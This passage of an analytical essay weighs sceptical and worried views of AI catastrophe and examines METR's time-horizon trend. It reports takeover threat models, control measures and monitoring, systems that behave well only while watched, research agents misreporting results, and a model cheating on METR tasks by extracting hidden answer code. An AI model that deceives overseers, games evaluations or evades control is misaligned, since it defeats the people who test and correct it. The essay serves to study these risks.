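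LeCun is reassured by the history of aircraft, in which engineers learned from failures and improved the next model. This worked partly because investigators could study a crash afterward, and an existential catastrophe might leave no one to do so. LeCun could answer that weaker systems will fail first, in smaller ways, and that engineers will learn from those failures. His argument would then depend on those lessons applying to stronger systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

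A more general argument would apply to any design. According to *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, nobody can get good at solving problems without a supply of problems, and the only source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. So a system confined to a data centre couldn't become good at everything just by thinking. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* similarly argues that AI has done best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where it gets quick feedback on whether its answers are right. Curing cancer requires experiments on living things that take years to respond, and greater intelligence can't do much to speed up those experiments.

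This is probably the best reason to expect some limits to last. It suggests that AI will become superhuman in some fields long before others, and that full superintelligence will take longer than computing power alone would suggest. But it doesn't show that the slow fields are the dangerous ones. Breaking into computers, for example, is dangerous and gives quick feedback. Even if the argument is right, companies can collect the experience they need by selling AI systems to everyone, which they are already doing.

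It is harder to say whether AI research is a slow field or a fast one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks it is a lot like mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. Patel expects models to master AI research just as suddenly, because it also rewards persistence and has many easy gains left. The agents that failed to write publishable papers did persist, but with the wrong ideas. Patel may still be right about the parts of research that have a clear score, and nobody knows how much of the progress towards superintelligence depends on the other parts.

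The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues also hint at whether the agents' poor judgement will last. Letting the model do more reasoning improved the papers, but asking Fable 5 to redesign the set-up around the agents didn't help much. The AI reviewer noticed many of the faults that the human experts later complained about. If AI can recognise bad research better than it can produce good research, developers could use the reviewer's verdicts to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the reviewer might reject every paper, good or bad.

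When asked to explain why a limit will last, sceptics reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts the change, just as nobody has to prove that a monkey can't reach the moon by climbing. El Louadi (2025) makes the most sweeping version of this argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He says that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, independent strategic awareness or deadly misalignment in the sixty years since Good described an intelligence explosion, and that people should become more sceptical the longer this continues.

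A long wait is some evidence against predictions of a short one, but it is weak evidence about something that requires abilities no system yet has. There were no nuclear explosions in the first forty years after the discovery of radioactivity either. El Louadi also presents a chart in which annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. However, scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit.

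The burden of proof also depends on the claim. Someone who says that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 needs a good argument, while someone who says only that it might has much less to prove. Someone who says that precautions are unnecessary because the present faults will remain is also predicting that thousands of researchers will fail to fix them.

### Is the danger too distant to work on?

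The sceptical case can hold even if the limits are temporary, provided the danger is very far away. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that a superintelligence could in principle cause human extinction. But they argue that the unknowns multiply so quickly as forecasters look further ahead that planning for distant scenarios is impractical. They conclude that extinction by AI shouldn't be a global priority alongside nuclear war and pandemics, because governments can pass only so many laws and researchers have only so much time.

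This argument works only if preparing would take less time than the danger will take to arrive. A danger fifteen years away leaves plenty of time if the research and treaties would take two years, but not enough if they would take twenty.

By late 2026 some well-informed people thought there was hardly any time left. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself saw a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, though he worried that others were treating a possibility as the expected result. They could all be badly wrong, but anyone who sets the problem aside as too distant has to be confident that they are.

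Naam's evidence doesn't justify that confidence. He argues that a sudden explosion isn't close, but he still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". Noah Smith, who published Naam's September post on his blog, wrote in his introduction that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without an explosion. That would leave fourteen years to prepare, which is much better than one but hardly a reason to delay preparing.

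Useful safety work can begin before a technology matures. LeCun is right that engineers in 1925 couldn't have designed safety features for jets, but in 1926 the United States passed the Air Commerce Act, under which the government began to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. This work didn't depend on foreseeing jets, and the country had decades of practice at it by the time jets carried passengers. Richards and colleagues themselves support some research that bears on existential risk, such as work on detecting manipulation by AI systems, because it has benefits now. They object to giving extinction top priority, so their position is closer to Chappell's than the title of their essay suggests.

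Their most distinctive argument is that people will get plenty of warning. AI systems depend on human beings for electricity, chips, mining and repairs. A superintelligence that wanted to survive would have no reason to kill the people it relied on until machines could do all of this work, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Each step towards a fully automated economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could stop and reconsider, and so would giving AI control of weapons.

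This is a strong argument against a sudden extinction caused by an AI that intends to keep operating afterwards. It is weaker against a permanent loss of control, since a system can depend on people and still dominate them, as farmers do with cattle. It also doesn't cover Nielsen's cultist, who wouldn't care whether the power stations kept running. And a checkpoint works only if people notice that they have reached it and are willing to stop. They may not be willing when each step towards automation is very profitable for someone.

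### Can a system that fails at simple things be dangerous?

The last inference is probably the most common one outside the field. If a chatbot can't do something a child finds easy, worrying that it or its successors could defeat humanity seems silly. LeCun's remarks about cats encourage this thought, although his own argument doesn't depend on it.

AI's failures at easy tasks don't show that it will fail at hard ones, because its abilities are uneven in ways that people's aren't. A person who couldn't count the chairs in a room wouldn't be a good mathematician. Kirgis and colleagues note, however, that language models still haven't mastered SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, though they score almost perfectly on much more technical tests. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* describes AI in mid-2026 as still weak in many places. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working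 alone for 14 hours at a cost of $251, built a software package that would have taken a human engineer two to seventeen weeks.

Mitchell, writing as a sceptic, also warns against assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines. She cites the long-standing observation that computers could play chess long before they could do what toddlers do. This is a reason not to be too impressed when a model solves a hard problem or too relieved when it fails an easy one, because neither result is good evidence of what else it can do.

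A system also doesn't need to be clever to kill a lot of people, and its mistakes can be part of the danger. Richards and colleagues concede that an AI connected to nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe, and think this more likely with a flawed, less intelligent system than with a superintelligent one. Their example is the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which is only a simple set of instructions on a tape. Marcus, a harsh critic of language models, signed the 2023 letter that asked for a pause. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he argued that unreliable systems in wide use are a serious danger whether or not superintelligence is coming.

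Present limits are stronger evidence against the idea that a current system could deliberately seize power. A takeover would presumably require a long plan, and long plans depend on ordinary abilities that the research agents lacked, such as keeping track of time, remembering instructions and noticing that an approach has failed. Small errors also add up. If a system gets each step of a 100-step plan right 99% of the time and cannot correct mistakes, the whole plan works only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 95% per step, it works less than 1% of the time.

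Agents can correct many of their mistakes. During the research experiments, the agents' helpers made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. Companies also run many copies of a model at once. If each of 100 copies had an independent 1% chance of carrying out some harmful plan, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts probably wouldn't be independent, and the true figure would be lower. The failed attempts would also give people a warning, if someone noticed and understood them.

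## The case that AI will be powerful but ordinary

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI's current limitations lasting. In "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They compare AI to electricity, so calling it "normal" doesn't imply that its effects will be minor.

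A strong or weak new model therefore has little bearing on their view. The two authors found it strange that interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. In a guide to their ideas in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they explained that they expect AI to change society slowly even if its capabilities advance quickly.

### Invention, application and adoption

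Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to firms, laws and habits. Researchers can improve a model in months, but the later stages depend on how fast people and organisations can change.

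The main historical example for this view is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, left everything else where it was, and gained little. The main advantage of electricity was that wires could carry power anywhere in the building, so owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings, new jobs, and changes in hiring and training. According to the economic historian Paul David, the gains didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

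Adoption is also slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic made a tool for hospitals that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics. This clue worked very well in old records, because doctors had prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, but it was no help with patients whose sepsis nobody had noticed yet. Errors like this are hard to spot in a complicated model, which helps explain why institutions keep to simple ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

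Developers of self-driving cars faced a similar problem before they had a finished product. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But unlike a lost game of chess, a crash can kill someone, so companies could expand their trials only gradually, and the process took over two decades.

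Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. They think self-driving cars took much longer because their software learns less from each hour on the road. They see no reason why AI must stay that inefficient, or why it should stop improving once it learns as efficiently as people do. One reader objected that human learners may not start from scratch, because evolution has already given them abilities that they only have to apply to driving. That is plausible, but a general AI system could also bring abilities from its earlier training.

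People still have to check what a machine has learned, however quickly it learns. If human drivers kill one person per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were no worse, even if the cars had learned to drive very quickly. The limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe on how fast AI is adopted are strongest where people insist on proof before they allow a machine to be used, and much weaker where nobody does.

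### Who sets the pace?

Alexander and his colleagues think Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool holds meetings, pays millions and trains its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can type a treatment plan into a chatbot. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% said they used AI daily or several times a week.

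In their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a much lower figure for doctors. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The 12% and 76% figures are too far apart to describe the same behaviour among the same doctors. The guide also distinguishes between having access to a tool and using it much. ChatGPT had for almost a year offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, yet fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

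National figures on AI use can support either side. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, less than two years after it reached the mass market. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes, AI use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker. Alexander and his colleagues answer that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official could settle a country's tariffs in a single session with a chatbot. Some reports claimed that the Trump administration had done roughly this, but the administration denied it.

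More recent evidence suggests that businesses have reasons for going slowly. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan's July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, describes his team's tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The standard tests his team examined give the same score to an agent that succeeds on the same 70% of tasks every time and an agent that has a 30% chance of failing at any task. The first is useful because its owner can give it only the tasks it can do, while the second needs constant supervision.

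Narayanan also argued that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI made the coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, engineers would finish the same work in two-thirds of the time, so they could produce 50% more. He thinks the other work may even grow as coding gets easier. This fits the GitHub data from Demirer and colleagues, in which coding activity rose far more than releases did.

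The slow-adoption account is hardest to defend for AI laboratories. Their staff are experts in using AI, they face little regulation, and they can start using a model as soon as it works. Alexander and his colleagues expect laboratories to automate AI research while most other organisations are still working out how to use chatbots. If METR's guess about AI's share in Anthropic's recent acceleration is even roughly right, adoption there is already well advanced. People could still be the bottleneck if agents keep showing the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found.

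Narayanan and Kapoor say AI's risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress inside a laboratory matters less. But a company that uses a model for its own research has, in an important sense, deployed it. And the agents that hacked into real companies did so during tests, not while working for customers.

Slow adoption doesn't give much protection against criminals either. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a factory or wait for a hospital committee. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that society can strengthen its defences and that defenders can use AI too. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they were answering, had accepted their account of jobs but rejected their account of safety. Those positions are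 consistent, because the two accounts share few premises.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety rests mainly on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do, while power is the ability to change one's environment. A chess program that can beat everyone on Earth has very little power. For people to lose control, a very capable system would first have to gain a lot of power and then use it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop such a system from gaining power, so they try to keep it from using that power against people by giving it the right aims, which is the goal of alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent systems from gaining that much power.

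They suggest auditing and monitoring AI systems, giving each system access only to what its task requires, and installing automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. They don't expect a person to approve every action, because the reviewer would either approve actions without scrutiny or put the business at a disadvantage to competitors that skip the check.

The same competition could weaken the other safeguards, since a system with wider access can often do more for its owner. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that unsafe products tend to fail. Of the four self-driving companies they compare, Waymo had the best safety record and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. However, a car crash is easy to see and to blame on the manufacturer. They admit that social media went differently, because its harms are much harder to trace to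 a product, and competition pushed companies towards feeds that relied more on recommendation algorithms.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the idea of superintelligence. They don't think mice, people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Like Grace, they think modern people owe their power to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than to better brains. They see AI as another such tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. They therefore think the right comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent. Narayanan discussed the same theme in October 2026 on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

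Alexander and his colleagues answer the objection about scales with a spoof paper from 2017, in which Ben Garfinkel and others pretended to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too. It isn't obvious whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the complaint that intelligence is vague, because a vague concept can still have clear cases.

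Chess shows how the argument that people with AI will be more capable than AI alone could fail. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. Such a player is officially in charge but contributes nothing. If most important work became like chess, people with AI would be no more capable than AI alone, and employers would have a reason to remove the people.

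Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to outperform people at few real tasks by as much as it does at chess. They think that people's main weakness is speed, which rarely matters outside games, and that people already perform close to the best possible level in many fields. Nobody will ever predict the exact weather a year ahead, for example, because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

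In its reply, the AI Futures Project accepts that some limits exist but asks why they should lie at the human level, when there isn't really a single human level. The best person in a city usually outperforms the best in a village, and new tools and methods keep raising the record. Assuming that the current record is the limit is like concluding that nothing can go faster than 25 miles an hour because the fastest person runs at that speed.

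Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their guide that they had never claimed a biological ceiling, since training, data and tools, including AI, can all keep improving human performance. A reader of the reply also noticed that its examples don't suggest an explosion, because athletes break records by ever smaller amounts. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason to think that AI's limits are close to humanity's. A car's speed, for example, isn't limited by human muscle and bone.

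### Would a dangerous system fail earlier tests?

Bostrom's paper-clip story requires somebody to give a dangerously literal machine a lot of power. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this would happen, because a system would first have to prove itself on less important tasks. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned, and nobody would put it in charge of anything bigger.

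Organisations aren't always so careful. In July 2025 the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X withdrew Grok briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Alexander and his colleagues hadn't expected such a prominent company to skip such a basic check.

Grok's failure was obvious, but early tests are less useful against a system that behaves well only while little is at stake, just as an accountant who plans to steal millions has good reason to be honest with the petty cash. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this possibility and call it an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a system, use other AI to detect deception, and protect whatever the system might attack. They class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative risk", one that further research might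 show to be zero.

Alexander and his colleagues think ordinary security works only against opponents of ordinary ability. The CIA no doubt protects its computers very well, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. If a system were much cleverer than its guards, Alexander and his colleagues would want it to have no wish to escape in the first place. They agree that safeguards of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are valuable for systems close to human level, partly because they give people time to find something better.

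### Where the two teams agree

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three "AI 2027" authors published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". It grew out of a workshop where members of both teams spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Much of the agreement between the two teams depends on what they call strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything those people do faster and more cheaply. Both teams expect AI to be a normal technology until roughly that point, because when AI takes over one part of a job, the parts that still need people limit the overall speed. They agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal, since it could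 take over the remaining parts too. The three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

They also agree more about safety than their earlier essays suggest. All five say that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that current AI shouldn't control critical systems by itself. Admitting that tests often miss misalignment weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a dangerous system would fail early and obviously, but it strengthens their argument for limiting what any system can do, however well it has behaved.

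The largest remaining disagreement is over whether a laboratory could build strong AGI mostly by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would require long experience of the real world, which would hold back progress however good the research became. "AI 2027" says that progress could speed up dramatically once AI systems have fully automated AI research, and that this will more likely than not happen within a decade.

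Narayanan returned to this in his 2026 keynote in AI as Normal Technology. He said that a company could announce recursive self-improvement when all it had built was a system that tries small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work. He argued that even a more impressive version wouldn't automatically lead to superintelligence, because clinical trials, for example, would still often take 10 to 15 years. But he presented his framework as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He and Kapoor had written in 2025 that such a development would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

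The teams still disagree about whether people could control strong AGI without solving alignment. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author expect other safeguards to fail as systems become more superhuman, though they might eventually hand over important decisions to AI that had been rigorously shown to be safe. Narayanan said in the keynote that a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI were perfectly aligned. He thinks people can refuse to give AI that much power, but he said this would take hard political work and might not succeed.

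## How far trends in capability can be extrapolated

The two teams disagree by decades about when strong AGI might arrive, and people who favour the earlier dates often cite a chart from METR, which studied Anthropic's rate of progress. METR estimates how long a software task each leading model can complete, and that length has doubled at fairly regular intervals since 2019. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the chart with Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a computer chip kept doubling, which held for more than 50 years. If METR's trend lasts even two more years, AI systems should be able to do software projects that take a person months.

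### How METR measures a time horizon

The method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with a collection of tasks that a computer can mark. One of the easiest, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A harder one, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from only a few examples. The hardest take eight hours or more.

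METR pays skilled programmers to do the tasks and times them. It leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one programmer takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.

Each AI model then tries every task several times. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

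probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half. Setting the probability to 80% instead gives:

80% time horizon = h × (¼)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 1 would therefore have an 80% horizon of one hour. Kwa and colleagues found a slightly wider gap in 2025, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

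The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space, and draw the best-fitting straight line through the points. From 2019 to early 2025, the fitted horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

A model with a two-hour time horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having a 50% chance of success on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

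### The latest readings

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured many models. The first four rows below come from those measurements, and the last comes from ones METR made soon afterwards.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
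| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The intervals get very wide towards the bottom. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein on the result for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. None of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, and 31 took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, so it had to estimate the times for the rest.

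Reasonable changes to the analysis also affect the estimated horizons. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter, then tried other ways of fitting the curve. Some of these lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% but raised their 80% horizons. Excluding publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to about seven. Most of these changes lowered the 50% estimates for the newest models, though the estimates stayed within the very wide intervals.

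METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. The figure therefore indicates that Mythos had reached the limit of what those tasks can reliably measure.

METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

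### From 16 hours to a month

A common target for extrapolation is a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because a new employee needs roughly that long to learn enough to be useful. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings.

How soon AI systems reach a time horizon of one month of work depends on which doubling time is used. METR's January figures gave a doubling every 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with 207 days in the original study. Several more recent estimates are close to four months. The answer also depends on the success rate required. Mythos had a horizon of only three to four hours at 80% success, and from 3.1 hours, a month of work is 5.75 doublings away.

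| Doubling time | To 167 hours at 50% success | To 167 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 17 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 23 months |
| 207 days | 23 months | 39 months |

Counted from March 2026, the six dates range from January 2027 to the middle of 2029. All of them come from the same model and chart. The November figures point to the early part of the range, since a model that starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in the summer of 2027.

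Models become able to do month-long tasks gradually. If Mythos had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, the fitted curve would already give it about a 12% chance of completing a 167-hour task. By the time it could do such tasks 80% of the time, its 50% horizon would be about 860 hours. The curve deserves little trust that far out, but it shows that "AI can do a month's work" could describe systems several years apart.

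Forecasters sometimes give a margin of error for such dates, but it may not cover every major source of uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how AI coding affects software companies, fits a trend to METR's data after removing every model above 16 hours. It then repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different selections of models. The spread of the results shows how much a few models can change the trend, but not whether METR chose the right tasks or whether the trend will continue. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their own uncertainty came from those two questions.

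### Work that a computer can't mark

The most common complaint about METR's chart is that the tasks aren't much like real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or threaten anyone. A computer marks every task, so none of them can depend much on judgement. The model doesn't have to deal with other people, it rarely has to ration money or time, and it can usually recover from a single mistake. He also thinks that the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative.

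METR's staff accept much of this. One of the method's main developers writes in a METR note (2026) that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

The reply to Witkin is that METR's figures could be wrong about the level of capability and still be right about the trend. If the figures were ten times too high for real work, that would be 3.3 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would lag about 13 months behind the chart. Kwa and colleagues checked whether the trend was different on messier work. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier half of the tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. This evidence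 is fairly good but limited, because even the messier half consisted of tasks that a computer could mark.

Naam's data come from outside that set. In his November article, he calculates that OpenAI's models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks inside the company that took people about 16 minutes, after an adjustment in the models' favour. For Google the figure was about nine minutes. He estimates that extrapolations of METR's chart were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

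Part of that gap arises because METR times contractors who have never seen the project before. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a specialist 16 minutes might therefore count as two or three hours on METR's scale.

Even if Naam is right about the starting point, the date moves less than one might expect. Going from 16 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings, or a little over three years at four months each. Naam himself notes that a hundredfold error amounts to only seven doublings. His argument therefore depends more on his other finding, that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the trend on the chart. That finding covers only a few months, and it could be misleading if staff gave the models harder jobs as the models improved, because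 the success rate would then understate the progress. But if the slower growth lasts, METR's trend is a poor guide to the work that matters most for building the next model.

METR's November update supports both sides to some extent. The trend continued on tasks whose answers a computer can check. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the weak judgement that Kirgis and colleagues saw in AI research agents, and the general tendency of AI to do best where it gets quick feedback.

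### Other ways the line could bend

Difficulty may not rise at a constant rate as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of METR's tasks was for an AI, then compared this with how long it took a person. Over most of the range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time, but two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard. A model could therefore jump from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one without getting much better, while the next tenfold jump, from 30 minutes to five hours, required much more improvement. They warn that there could be more flat or steep stretches among tasks that nobody has written yet. If month-long tasks lie on a steep stretch, growth in time horizons will slow even if models keep improving at the same speed.

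Cheating makes the newest readings harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the affected runs gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR didn't consider any of these estimates reliable. The lowest and highest estimates differ by more than four and a half doublings, equivalent to about 18 months of progress.

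AI companies have kept the trend going partly by using more computing power, and nobody can multiply spending indefinitely. A company that tripled its budget every year would be spending 243 times as much after five years, and data centres also need power stations and grid connections that take years to build. Kwa and colleagues thought that limits on computing power could slow the trend, though better algorithms might partly make up for it. The recent speed-up may also include a one-off gain from moving computing power into reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which models practise on problems. Companies could increase that computing power very quickly because they started from so little, but once it takes up most of the training budget, it can't grow faster than the budget does.

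A time horizon also leaves out what the work costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an attempt to include it, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which spending on an AI and spending on a person buy the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had spent very roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000, and their expenditure horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of the two oldest models turned out to be noise. AI was therefore better value only for small budgets, though this is just one contest and newer models may do better. A longer time horizon would mean less in practice if using AI for the last few hours of every task cost more than hiring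 a human expert.

### Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, publishes a second measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines scores from many tests into one number, using the same kind of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so a model gets more credit for passing tests that most models fail. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the index can draw on far more tests than METR does because it doesn't convert anything into human working time, but the result is harder to interpret. People have no intuitive sense, for example, of what five extra points would let a model do.

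Epoch's index and METR's time horizon show fairly similar rates of progress. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that rate, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. Epoch's index doesn't depend on a handful of very long tasks, so the similarity suggests that METR's recent rate isn't just a result of which tasks it uses.

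They aren't fully independent, though. Most of the tests in the index are also ones a computer can mark, so the index also measures judgement poorly. And the index rises in a straight line while METR's horizon rises exponentially, even though both describe the same models, so whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the units.

Nguyen and Fithian found something similar in METR's data. They gave each model an ability score without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's chart almost perfectly. METR's line may therefore be a good measure of how quickly models are improving at this kind of task, but a worse measure of how many hours of human work they can replace.

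### Does the trend feed on itself?

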